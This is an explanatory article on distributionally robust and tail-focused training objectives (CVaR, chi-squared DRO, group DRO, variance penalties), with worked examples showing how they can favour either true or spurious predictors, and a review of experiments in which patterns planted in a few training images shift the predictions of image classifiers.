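# Tail-focused training and spurious features that fit a few rare examples

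## True predictors, spurious predictors and training on the worst losses

A classifier assigns labels to inputs such as photographs or sentences, and a neural network learns to do this from labelled examples. A loss function gives each example a number, called the loss, which is larger when the network gives the correct label a lower probability. Ordinary training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. Tail-focused training puts extra weight on the examples, or groups of examples, with the highest losses. It is usually meant to help minorities in the data, such as speakers with an uncommon accent, because a low average loss can hide the network's errors on them.

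Networks also learn features that match the right label in a few training examples and are useless everywhere else. Training on the worst losses could make a network more likely to use such a feature. If the few examples that carry it have high losses, a tail-focused method gives them more weight, which increases the gain from fitting them by any available means. On the other hand, researchers use the same methods against misleading features that run through most of a dataset, so one might expect them to work against rare ones too.

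### A face classifier and a pink background

In *Stolen Memories*, Leino and Fredrikson (2019) trained a network to recognise people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of face photographs. One training photograph of Tony Blair has a distinctive pink background. They mapped which regions of an image most influenced the output "Tony Blair". The most influential region was Blair's face in three test photographs, but the background in the pink training photograph.

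Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, retell the case in a stronger form, in which the classifier gave a higher likelihood of "Tony Blair" to all images with pink backgrounds. The original figure shows only that the network relied on the background for one image, which was in the training set. The stronger claim is the one that matters for a network in use, but testing it requires placing the pink background behind other people's faces and checking whether the likelihood of "Tony Blair" rises.

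Leino and Fredrikson were concerned with privacy, because a network's odd use of a feature can reveal that a particular photograph was in its training set. Their explanation of where such features come from also applies outside privacy. Some features separate the classes in the training sample only by coincidence. In their hypothetical example, every celebrity wears sunglasses in 10% of their pictures, so sunglasses carry no information about identity. But if one celebrity happens to wear them in 30% of their pictures in the training set, a network trained on that set may use sunglasses as evidence for that person.

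### Features that determine the label and features that do not

Yang and colleagues make the distinction precise by treating every input as a combination of two parts. One part, $x_{\text{inv}}$, holds the features that causally determine the label. The other, $x_{\text{sp}}$, holds spurious features, which may correlate with the label but have no causal tie to it. Two functions then generate each example:

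$$x = \Phi_X(x_{\text{inv}}, x_{\text{sp}}), \qquad y = \Phi_Y(x_{\text{inv}}).$$

In the Blair photograph, $x_{\text{inv}}$ is the face and $x_{\text{sp}}$ is the pink background. The input $x$ depends on both, but the label $y$ depends only on the face.

A *true predictor* is a model that uses features that determine the label both in the training data and outside it. A *spurious predictor* is a model that uses a feature correlated with the label in the training data but not causally tied to it. Real networks often use both kinds of feature (the Blair classifier relied on the face when classifying the test photographs), so the two are probably best treated as ends of a range.

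Spurious features also differ in how much of the training data they cover. A *common shortcut* gives the right label on most training examples and the wrong one on a minority. A *rare shortcut* is present in only a few training examples, where it matches the label. Yang and colleagues measure rarity by the probability $\gamma$ that an input contains a spurious feature; $\gamma$ is close to zero for a rare shortcut.

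Training data alone may not separate a true predictor from a spurious one. Suppose a rule $g$ identifies people by their faces, and a rule $h$ outputs "Tony Blair" whenever the background is pink and otherwise copies $g$. Suppose also that $g$ correctly labels the training photograph of Blair against a pink background, with the same confidence as $h$. Then $g$ and $h$ have the same output, and therefore the same loss, on every training example. Any objective that depends only on those losses, such as their average, maximum or variance, has the same value for both rules. The rules would give different outputs on a photograph of somebody else against a pink background, but the training set contains none.

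That tie is easily broken. If the face in the pink photograph is hard to recognise, $g$ has a higher loss there than $h$, so the spurious predictor fits the training data better. The situation is better with a common shortcut, because it gives the wrong label on a minority of the training examples, and these distinguish it from the true predictor. But there may be too few of them to change the average loss much.

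### Counterexamples, carriers and outliers

Work on robust training tends to group rare examples together as "hard", "atypical" or high-loss. At least three different things go under those names.

A *counterexample* is a training example on which a common shortcut gives the wrong label. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. Of its 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. These 56 images are correctly labelled counterexamples to the rule "land in the background means landbird", and a network has to use features of the bird to classify them correctly.

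A *carrier of a rare shortcut* is a training example that contains a rare spurious feature alongside the features that determine its label. The pink photograph of Blair is one. Its label is also correct, but a network can fit it by learning either the features that determine the label or the spurious feature, which is useless on new photographs.

An *outlier* is a training example that is mislabelled, corrupted or outside the population of interest. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, created outliers by randomly flipping labels in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. A record marked "reoffended" for someone who did not is an outlier, and the network should not fit it.

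All three kinds of example can have a high loss early in training, and the size of the loss does not reveal the cause. Extra weight on the waterbirds on land pushes a network to rely on the bird, while extra weight on a mislabelled record pushes it towards an error. The effect of extra weight on the pink photograph depends on which of the two features the network can use more easily. The kinds can also overlap. For example, a photograph of a waterbird on land with a photographer's stamp in the corner would be a counterexample to one shortcut and contain another.

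### The objectives

Write $\ell_i$ for the loss on training example $i$, out of $n$ examples. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), minimizes

$$J_{\text{ERM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i .$$

Every example counts equally.

*Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) replaces the equal weights with the worst ones from a stated set $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$J_{\text{DRO}} = \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \ell_i , \qquad q_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i q_i = 1 .$$

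Training finds the permitted reweighting of the data under which the network's loss is highest, then lowers the loss under that reweighting. The result depends on which reweightings $\mathcal{Q}$ permits. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) studies sets that contain every distribution within a fixed distance of the original one, using a family of distance measures called f-divergences. A larger distance lets more of the weight move to examples with high losses.

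*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, is the version of DRO that caps each weight separately. In the notation of Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, the cap is

$$q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n} .$$

The worst weighting under this cap gives the maximum weight to the highest loss, then to the next highest, and so on until the weights add up to 1. CVaR is therefore the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary average, and at $\alpha = 1/n$ it is the single highest loss. Liu and colleagues describe a common way to train on CVaR by giving more weight to the highest losses in each small batch of data, so different examples get more weight as the network changes.

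CVaR comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, wanted portfolios with a low average loss in the bad cases, and they showed that one can compute CVaR as a minimum over a threshold $\eta$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(\ell_i - \eta,\, 0) \right\} .$$

(They index it by $\beta = 1-\alpha$ and use $\alpha$ for the threshold.) The expression divides the total excess above the threshold $\eta$ by $\alpha n$, then adds $\eta$. Raising $\eta$ slightly increases the added term and reduces the excess of every loss above the threshold by the same amount, so the two effects cancel when exactly $\alpha n$ losses lie above $\eta$. At that point the expression equals the average of those $\alpha n$ losses. This form lets an optimizer adjust the threshold and the model together. The joint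 problem is convex whenever the loss is convex in the model's parameters, which is generally not true for neural networks.

Suppose a network has these losses on ten training examples:

0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.4, 2.0.

They sum to 5.0, so the ERM objective is 0.5. For CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$, the worst fifth is two examples, and the average of 1.4 and 2.0 is 1.7. The threshold formula gives the same value. With $\eta = 1$, the excesses are 0.4 and 1.0, and $1 + 1.4/2 = 1.7$. Any threshold between 0.4 and 1.4 also gives 1.7, while a threshold of 0.3 gives 1.75, which is above the minimum. When $\alpha n$ is not a whole number, the last example in the tail gets a partial weight. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the cap is 0.4, and CVaR is $0.4 \times 2.0 + 0.4 \times 1.4 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 1.44$. Rockafellar and Uryasev's first paper avoided this complication by assuming continuous loss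 distributions. A later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers discrete ones, such as a finite list of training losses.

*χ²-DRO* (chi-squared DRO) limits how far the weights depart from equality in total, with no separate cap on each. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use it for groups whose membership nobody has recorded. On a finite training set the condition is

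$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (n q_i - 1)^2 \le r, \qquad r = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right)^2 ,$$

where $\alpha$ is again the size of the smallest group that one wants to protect. (Zhai and colleagues put a factor of ½ on both sides, which leaves the set unchanged.) In plain terms, a weighting may concentrate heavily on a few examples so long as the sum of squared departures stays within the budget $r$.

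For the ten losses, the two objectives compare as follows.

| $\alpha$ | CVaR | χ²-DRO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The row for $\alpha = 0.2$ shows that χ²-DRO can concentrate more weight on rare examples than CVaR can. CVaR must spread its weight over at least two of the ten examples, while χ²-DRO can train on the worst example alone, because putting all the weight on one example uses only 9 of its χ² budget of 16. The same happens at a realistic size in Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 of 4,795 images. The χ² budget that covers this group is about 7,161, and putting all the weight on one image uses 4,794 of it. CVaR at the same $\alpha$ must spread its weight over at least 56 images.

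*Group DRO* needs a group label on every training example. With $n_g$ examples in group $g$, it minimizes

$$J_{\text{group}} = \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell_i ,$$

the average loss of whichever group does worst. Sagawa and colleagues arrive at it by letting $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every mixture of the groups; the worst mixture is always a single group. In Waterbirds the groups are the four combinations of bird type and background. Since the groups come from prior knowledge of the shortcut, somebody has to have suspected the shortcut first. Researchers usually judge the result by *worst-group accuracy*, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

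The last objective adds a *variance penalty* to the average:

$$J_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i + \lambda V ,$$

where $V$ is the variance of the losses and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the strength. It asks for losses that are low and also similar to each other. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proposed a version with $\lambda\sqrt{V/n}$ in place of $\lambda V$; in both versions $\lambda = 0$ gives back ERM. Their reason had nothing to do with minorities. They proved that, with high probability, the expected loss on new data exceeds the average training loss by at most a term proportional to $\sqrt{V/n}$ plus a term that shrinks roughly like $1/n$. Between two models with the same average training loss, the one with the lower variance thus has the tighter guarantee. Other versions take the variance across *environments*,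 batches of data gathered under one set of conditions, such as one hospital or one day.

The variance penalty and χ²-DRO are closely related. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) shows that, for bounded losses, a robust objective of this type approximates the average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation. On a finite list of losses, χ²-DRO equals $\bar\ell + \sqrt{r}\, s$ as long as the budget $r$ is small enough that no example's weight reaches zero. Here $\bar\ell$ is the mean loss and $s$ is the standard deviation. For the ten losses, $s$ is about 0.62, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ the budget $r$ is 1, which gives the 1.12 in the table.

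With a stronger penalty, $J_{\text{var}}$ and DRO behave differently. Under $J_{\text{var}}$, with $V$ as the mean squared deviation, the effective weight on example $i$ is $\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + 2\lambda(\ell_i - \bar\ell)\right)$. For an example with a loss of 0.1, this weight becomes negative once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.25, and training can then improve the objective by making the network *worse* on an example it handles well. DRO cannot do this because its weights are never negative.

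### What the guarantee covers

Statisticians and computer scientists brought DRO into machine learning because good average performance can hide poor performance on small subpopulations, and because the mix of subpopulations may differ between training and use. Hashimoto and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which users whom a system serves badly leave, their group's share of the next training set shrinks, and the retrained system serves the group's remaining members even worse.

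One of Duchi and Namkoong's simulations shows the intended effect. They generated 2,000 training points in which the outcome followed one linear rule about 95% of the time. In the other 5%, where the first input variable was unusually large, that variable had an extra effect on the outcome. An ERM fit mostly follows the majority rule, while the fully robust fit compromises by applying half of the extra effect to every point. As Duchi and Namkoong increased the robustness setting, the 90th-percentile loss fell and the average loss rose slightly. Giving up a little average performance makes sense here because the 5% follow a real pattern that will recur in new data, but the objective would favor them in the same way if the pattern were spurious.

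CVaR comes with a formal guarantee for this setting. If $\alpha$ equals the smallest group's share of the data, the average loss of the worst group is at most $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$. The proof takes a few lines. A group with $n_g$ examples has an average loss equal to the weighted sum with $q_i = 1/n_g$ on its members and zero elsewhere. Since $n_g \ge \alpha n$, these weights respect the cap $1/(\alpha n)$. CVaR is the maximum over all weightings that respect the cap, so it is at least as large as this one. Zhai and colleagues extend the chain by one step:

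$$\text{worst-group loss} \;\le\; \text{CVaR}_\alpha \;\le\; \chi^2\text{-DRO} .$$

Nobody needs to know who belongs to which group, only how small the smallest group is. That makes the result attractive.

Suppose that, among the ten examples, the one with loss 2.0 and one of those with loss 0.2 form a minority group. Its average loss is 1.1, and the other eight examples average 0.35. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is 1.7, which is a valid but loose upper bound on the group's loss, because CVaR averages the two worst examples regardless of their group. At $\alpha = 0.5$, which is larger than the group's share, CVaR is 0.86, below the group's average loss, so the guarantee fails. Hashimoto and colleagues note that their own bound, for χ²-DRO, becomes tighter when losses vary much more between groups than within them. Sagawa and colleagues raise a related concern that allowing a broad set of weightings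 can train a model for distributions that would never occur.

The guarantee limits how high losses can be, but it doesn't restrict which features a network uses to lower them. A low loss on the pink photograph counts the same whether the network relied on the face or the background. The guarantee also doesn't separate minorities from outliers, because CVaR weights outliers like any other high-loss examples. On a finite training set, it bounds only the training losses, and a network that fits every training example brings those close to zero regardless of how it performs on new data.

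The guarantee also covers only some shifts, because CVaR, χ²-DRO and group DRO all reweight examples already in the training data. Reweighting can counter a common shortcut. For example, the dataset contains 56 waterbirds on land, and giving them more weight makes the background a less reliable predictor. Reweighting can't do this for the pink background, because the counterexample, a photograph of someone else's face against pink, isn't in the training data and so has zero weight under every distribution in the set. Duchi and Namkoong point to Wasserstein balls as an alternative that includes distributions over new inputs, but these are tractable only in restricted cases.

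## A worked example: the same objective removes one shortcut and adopts another

The effect of a tail-focused objective depends on which predictor best fits the examples it gives more weight. An example with two predictors and invented losses shows how the same objective can rule out one shortcut and select another.

### When the choice changes

The *uneven predictor* has loss $a$ on common examples and a higher loss, $a + \Delta$, on a rare fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training set. The *even predictor* has loss $a + c$ on every example, with $c$ between 0 and $\Delta$, so it fits the rare examples better than the uneven predictor and the common ones worse.

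The uneven predictor's average loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\,(a+\Delta) = a + \varepsilon\Delta ,$$

so ERM selects the even predictor when $\varepsilon\Delta > c$.

For CVaR with $\alpha \ge \varepsilon$, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data contains all the rare examples, which make up a share $\varepsilon/\alpha$ of it. Common examples fill the rest. The uneven predictor's CVaR is therefore $a + \varepsilon\Delta/\alpha$, while the even predictor's is still $a + c$. CVaR selects the even predictor when

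$$\frac{\varepsilon\Delta}{\alpha} > c .$$

If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the tail contains only rare examples, and CVaR always selects the even predictor.

The two conditions differ only by the factor $1/\alpha$, which comes from CVaR's cap on the weights. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a rare example can count twenty times as much as under ERM. This factor is the same whether the predictor that fits the rare examples is true or spurious.

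This reversal can happen only if the loss takes more than two values. In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) consider a loss that is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. CVaR then equals the error rate divided by $\alpha$, capped at 1, so a deterministic classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR. Networks usually train on the log loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct label. A log loss of 0.1 means a probability of about 90%, 0.3 means 74% and 2.0 means 14%.

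### Case A: a common shortcut

Here the uneven predictor is spurious and relies on a common shortcut, like the background in Waterbirds. Its loss is 0.1 on the 95% of examples where the shortcut gives the right label and 2.0 on the other 5%, the counterexamples. The true predictor uses features that are harder to detect, such as the bird's shape, and has a loss of 0.3 on every example. So $\Delta = 1.9$ and $c = 0.2$.

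ERM selects the spurious predictor because its average loss is 0.195, compared with 0.3 for the true predictor. CVaR selects the true predictor, as tail-focused training is meant to do, when $0.095/\alpha > 0.2$, or equivalently when $\alpha < 0.475$.

### Case B: a rare shortcut

Now the true predictor has uneven losses, 0.1 on 99% of the examples and 3.0 on the remaining 1%, which are hard to recognise or mislabelled. Each of these rare examples contains a rare feature that matches its recorded label, as the pink background did in the photograph of Tony Blair. The spurious predictor uses those features and has a loss of 0.2 on every training example. Its good fit to the rare examples won't carry over to new data.

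ERM selects the true predictor because its average loss is 0.129, compared with 0.2 for the spurious one. CVaR selects the spurious predictor when $0.029/\alpha > 0.1$, or $\alpha < 0.29$.

| Objective | A: spurious | A: true | B: true | B: spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.195 | 0.30 | 0.129 | 0.20 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
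| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 2.00 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

At $\alpha = 0.4$, CVaR selects the true predictor in both cases, but this depends on the numbers in the example. If the rare examples in case B made up 2% of the data, CVaR would switch predictors at $\alpha = 0.58$, and no value of $\alpha$ would work for both cases. The worst-group guarantee covers the 5% minority in case A only if $\alpha$ is 0.05 or less, and at 0.05 CVaR selects the spurious predictor in case B by a wide margin.

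Case B also depends on the spurious predictor being slightly worse than the true one on common examples, which is why ERM rejects it. If its loss were 0.1 on common examples and 0.2 on rare ones, its average loss would be 0.101, and ERM would select it too. Tail-focused training would then increase the spurious predictor's advantage without changing the choice. In a small or heavily regularized network, using the rare features probably does raise the loss on common examples, because it takes up capacity the network needs elsewhere. In a very large network, the increase may be close to zero.

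### The variance penalty

The uneven predictor's losses have variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$, and the even predictor's have none. When ERM prefers the uneven predictor, a variance penalty of weight $\lambda$ reverses the choice if

$$\lambda > \frac{c - \varepsilon\Delta}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2} .$$

In case A the variance is about 0.171, and the penalty selects the true predictor once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.61. In case B the variance is about 0.083, and the penalty selects the spurious predictor once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.85. Any $\lambda$ above 0.85 therefore gives the same pair of results as CVaR with a small $\alpha$.

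Penalizing the standard deviation instead moves the thresholds to about 0.254 in case A and 0.246 in case B. No coefficient then selects the true predictor in both cases, and a coefficient of 0.25 selects the spurious one in both.

Maurer and Pontil anticipated something like case B. They expected their method to do worse than ERM when better predictors have more variable losses, but they called this "a somewhat unnatural situation". In their illustration, the better predictor always has a loss of ½, while the other has a loss of 0 or 1 with an average slightly above ½. ERM sometimes selects the worse predictor because it happened to do better on the sample, and a variance penalty guards against that. Lee, Park and Shin, in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, show that CVaR also helps here, because the probability of choosing the wrong predictor from $n$ examples can fall below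 $e^{-n/2}$ as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

In case B, though, the true predictor's losses vary because some examples are hard or mislabelled. Many datasets contain such examples, so the situation seems less unnatural than Maurer and Pontil suggested.

*Do We Need to Penalize Variance of Losses* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment relevant to the mislabelled version. The researchers flipped 20% of the training labels and trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, using an existing correction for noisy labels. With a variance penalty, the average loss on mislabelled examples fell faster, while the loss on correctly labelled ones changed little. They recommend rewarding variance instead, which improved test accuracy. They measured losses and accuracy, so the experiment doesn't identify the features the network used. But to learn an image's wrong label, a network needs something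 that distinguishes that image from correctly labelled ones, and a rare shortcut would be enough.

### How a plain variance penalty can reward higher losses

You can reduce the variance of a set of losses by lowering the high ones or raising the low ones. A plain variance penalty rewards both.

Suppose training cannot easily reduce the spurious predictor's loss of 2.0 on the counterexamples in case A. With $\lambda = 10$, its penalized objective is 1.91. If its loss on the other 95% of the data rises from 0.1 to 1.0, the average loss rises from 0.195 to 1.05, but the variance falls from 0.171 to 0.0475, and the objective falls to 1.525. The loss on the counterexamples is unchanged, and the predictor now gives the correct label a probability of 37% instead of 90% on that 95%.

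The incentive appears when the effective weight on common examples, which is proportional to $1 - 2\lambda\varepsilon\Delta$, becomes negative. This happens when $\lambda$ exceeds about 5.3 in case A and 17 in case B. When $\lambda$ exceeds 10.5 in case A, the objective ranks the spurious predictor below a predictor with a loss of 2.0 on every example. The true predictor, with a loss of 0.3 on every example, would still rank above both. The flaw therefore matters when a network can raise its low losses more easily than it can lower its high ones.

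*Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) shows that minimizing only the variance of the loss can maximize the error rate when the loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. A classifier with error rate $p$ then has loss variance $p(1-p)$, which is zero both for a perfect classifier and for one that is always wrong.

The same problem occurs with gains in finance. Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2025), in *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences*, compare two investments with three equally likely outcomes. One pays −0.3, 0.6 or 1.2, and the other pays −0.3, 0.6 or 2.4. The second matches the first in two outcomes and pays more in the third, yet its ratio of mean to standard deviation is lower (0.80 against 0.81) because the extra gain raises the standard deviation by a larger proportion than the mean. An investor holding the second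 could improve the ratio by giving away some of the best outcome.

CVaR and χ²-DRO don't have this flaw, because their weights are never negative. χ²-DRO matches a standard-deviation penalty only until some example's weight reaches zero. For the spurious predictor in case A, this happens at a coefficient of about 4.36, where χ²-DRO puts all its weight on the counterexamples and equals 2.0, the highest loss. At larger coefficients, χ²-DRO stays at 2.0 while the plain penalty keeps growing.

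But correcting the flaw doesn't solve the problem in case B. χ²-DRO selects the even predictor in both cases once $\alpha$ is below about 0.80, so it adopts the rare shortcut at a much milder setting than CVaR does.

### Case C: zero loss everywhere

If both predictors have zero loss on every training example, they tie under every objective, whatever the value of $\alpha$ or $\lambda$, just as the two rules for the Blair photograph do.

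Large networks often come close to this, but log losses only approach zero, so small differences remain. If every loss in case A is divided by 100, the condition $\varepsilon\Delta/\alpha > c$ is unchanged, and CVaR still switches at $\alpha = 0.475$. The variance, however, shrinks by a factor of 10,000 while the mean shrinks by only 100, so the penalty weight needed to select the true predictor rises from 0.61 to 61. As the losses shrink, a fixed variance penalty therefore has less and less effect on which predictor is selected, while CVaR selects the same predictor until the losses reach zero.

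### What the example leaves out

A real network isn't limited to two finished predictors. For example, it can change its confidence without changing its features. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) gives an example in which a label is correct with probability 0.8. Minimizing the average log loss gives a prediction of 0.8, but minimizing only the part of the loss above ½, as CVaR does when its threshold is ½, lowers the prediction to about 0.61.

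The same could happen in case B. Suppose there are two classes and the rare 1% are mislabelled. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the tail contains one mislabelled example for every four correct ones. If a network uses only true features and is equally confident on every example, it does best by giving the true label a probability of 0.8. Its CVaR is then about 0.50, which is still worse than the spurious predictor's 0.2. But if the network can't easily learn the rare features, training on CVaR may only lower its confidence.

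The example also compares only final losses and ignores how training reaches them. Networks tend to fit easy examples first, and CVaR shifts its weight as the losses change. A rare example may gain a large weight early on, then lose it once the network has fitted it using whichever feature was quickest to learn.

Small batches can also underestimate CVaR. In case B, about 37% of batches of 100 contain no rare example. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the true predictor's CVaR is 3.0 on the full data but averages only about 1.9 across all batches of that size. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) prove in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that batches never overestimate CVaR on average, and that the worst-case gap shrinks as $\alpha$ times the batch size grows. In their experiments with linear models, the error was negligible even for batches of ten, so the problem may be confined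 to very small $\alpha$.

The losses in all three cases are training losses. Lee and colleagues bound the gap between CVaR on a sample and CVaR on the population it came from, and their bound grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$. The factor that gives rare examples more influence therefore also increases the uncertainty about them. When Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, batch-based CVaR training did worse than ERM after about 40 passes through the data, even when they scored both by CVaR on test images. In case B with 1,000 training examples, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ averages over only 50 of them, and ten of those 50 are the hard or mislabelled ones.

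## A pattern planted in a handful of images

Case B assumed that a network can learn a feature that appears in only 1% of its training data. Yang and colleagues tested much rarer features on real networks. They added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, trained a network with ERM, and measured whether the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class on other images. One to three marked images among 50,000 or more were sometimes enough to produce this effect.

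The experiments date from 2022 and use small image classifiers, so the exact numbers may not hold for larger networks. They also don't test a tail-focused objective. But they show what ordinary training does with a rare shortcut, which is the baseline that CVaR or DRO would have to improve on.

### The marked images and the spurious score

Yang and colleagues used three standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), with 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000. In each dataset they picked a target class, such as the zeros in MNIST or the airplanes in CIFAR-10, and chose images from it at random. They added the pattern to the pixel values and clipped any that went out of range. They left the correct labels unchanged, so each marked image carries a rare shortcut.

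The number of images with the pattern ranged from 0 to 5,000 in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and from 0 to 1,000 in CIFAR-10. An MNIST class has about 6,000 images, so at 5,000 the pattern covers most of the class and is no longer rare. The interesting results come from the lower end, where 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 100 images have the pattern.

The researchers tested seven patterns. Three were small marks of increasing strength. Three were random noise spread over the image, drawn once and then kept fixed, with maximum pixel values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The last resembled the digit one, to test a pattern that overlaps with another class's true features.

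To measure what a network had learned, Yang and colleagues defined the *spurious score*. Let $p(x)$ be the predicted probability that test image $x$ belongs to the target class, and let $x'$ be the same image with the pattern added. The score is the share of test images for which

$$p(x') - p(x) > \epsilon .$$

They set $\epsilon$ to one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for ten classes. Suppose the target class is zero and a network gives these probabilities of "zero" for five test images:

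| Test image | Without pattern | With pattern | Increase | Above 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A seven | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.29 | yes |
| A six | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 | yes |
| A three | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | no |
| A nine | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 | no |
| A zero | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 | no |

Two of the five increases exceed 0.1, so the score is 0.4. The network may still label the marked seven correctly, because "seven" can have a higher probability than 0.30. The score can therefore detect an influence that doesn't yet cause errors. It also stays below 1, because if the network already gives "zero" a probability above 0.9 for a real zero, that probability can't rise by 0.1.

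A network trained without any carriers can also score above zero, because heavy noise may happen to push its output towards the target class. The relevant measure is therefore the increase over this baseline score.

### What one to a hundred carriers did

Yang and colleagues tried six combinations of dataset and target class. With the strongest noise pattern, the spurious score rose significantly in all six as the number of images carrying the pattern went from zero to three. In some cases one image was enough. They trained five networks with different random seeds for each setting, so a single lucky run doesn't explain the result.

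Weaker patterns had less effect. A pattern's average score correlated with how much it changed an image (0.91 in MNIST, 0.84 in Fashion-MNIST and 0.98 in CIFAR-10), although each correlation rests on only a few patterns. With the strongest of the small marks, fully connected networks learned the correlation from fewer than 100 images containing it, and a small convolutional network needed slightly more. The deeper convolutional networks, ResNets and VGG-16, hardly learned it. The figure of one to three images therefore applies to a strong pattern that covers the image, and a small mark in a corner can be much harder to learn. Larger networks were not consistently more susceptible, which differs from some findings on common shortcuts.

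Accuracy on ordinary test images changed little, so checking it alone would give no reason to suspect a problem. Across all the trained networks, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST, 85.9% and 90.3% on Fashion-MNIST, and 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues also added the pattern to every test image outside the target class. Even networks trained without the pattern were less accurate on these images, especially with the strongest noise. Accuracy began to fall further when around 10 to 100 training images carried the pattern, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the training set. The paper's figures of 0.001% to 0.01% are too small by a factor of about 17 to 20. The pattern thus affects predicted probabilities at far fewer training images than it takes to affect predicted labels.

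A *membership inference attack* uses a network's outputs to guess whether an image was in its training set. When few images were marked, these attacks were generally more accurate on marked images than on others, even in some cases where the network's accuracy on marked test images had not dropped.

### Photographs and single images

An artificial pattern may be unusually easy to learn, so Yang and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment with natural photographs. The NICO++ dataset labels each image with an object and a context, such as autumn, grass or dim light. They removed every training image with a given context, then put back a few that all showed the same object, so that "autumn" might appear only with airplanes. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, trained it further on the modified data, and counted how many autumn photographs of other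 objects it labelled as airplanes.

Ten photographs were enough for a significant increase in five of nine such trials, but not in the other four. Chance alone would produce far fewer than five significant results at the usual 5% threshold. Context is a broad visual property, probably more like the spread-out noise than a small mark.

Hartley and Tsaftaris studied an even rarer case because of a privacy concern. Hospitals remove patients' names from X-ray images before training, but sometimes a name remains, and a classifier might learn to associate it with that patient's diagnosis. In *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022), they placed a five-by-five-pixel letter "A" in the corner of one training image and compared its effect on the trained network with that of random patches of the same size.

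They repeated this with 100 randomly chosen images in MNIST and 100 in CIFAR-10. In the five strongest cases in each dataset, the "A" raised the average probability of the marked image's class by four to six percentage points more than a random patch did. Chance probably inflates these effects, since they are the largest out of a hundred. The effect was negative for some images and varied considerably with the random seed. A network can evidently learn a feature from a single image, but it doesn't do so reliably, and the effect on other images may be small.

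### Why the effect starts so suddenly

Yang and colleagues analyzed a linear model to see why so few carriers matter. There are two classes, labelled −1 and +1, and each input has two separate parts. The true features centre on $-x_{\text{inv}}$ for one class and $x_{\text{inv}}$ for the other, with noise of variance $\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2$. The spurious part centres on zero, except in a share $q$ of the +1 class, where it centres on the pattern $x_{\text{sp}}$. Its noise has variance $\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2$. (This $q$ has nothing to do with the weights $q_i$ in DRO.)

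The model fits the labels by least squares. The quantity of interest is the *prediction difference* $D$, the amount by which adding the pattern raises the model's output. In a linear model the increase is the same for every input, so a spurious score could only be 0 or 1, and $D$ is more informative. When $q$ is small, solving the model's equations without regularization gives approximately

$$D \approx u \cdot \frac{qR/2}{1 + qR/2}, \qquad R = \frac{\|x_{\text{sp}}\|^2}{\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2}, \qquad u = \frac{\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 + \|x_{\text{inv}}\|^2} .$$

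(The formula printed in the paper has the strength of the pattern in some places where the derivation gives the strength of the true features. The main observations still hold.)

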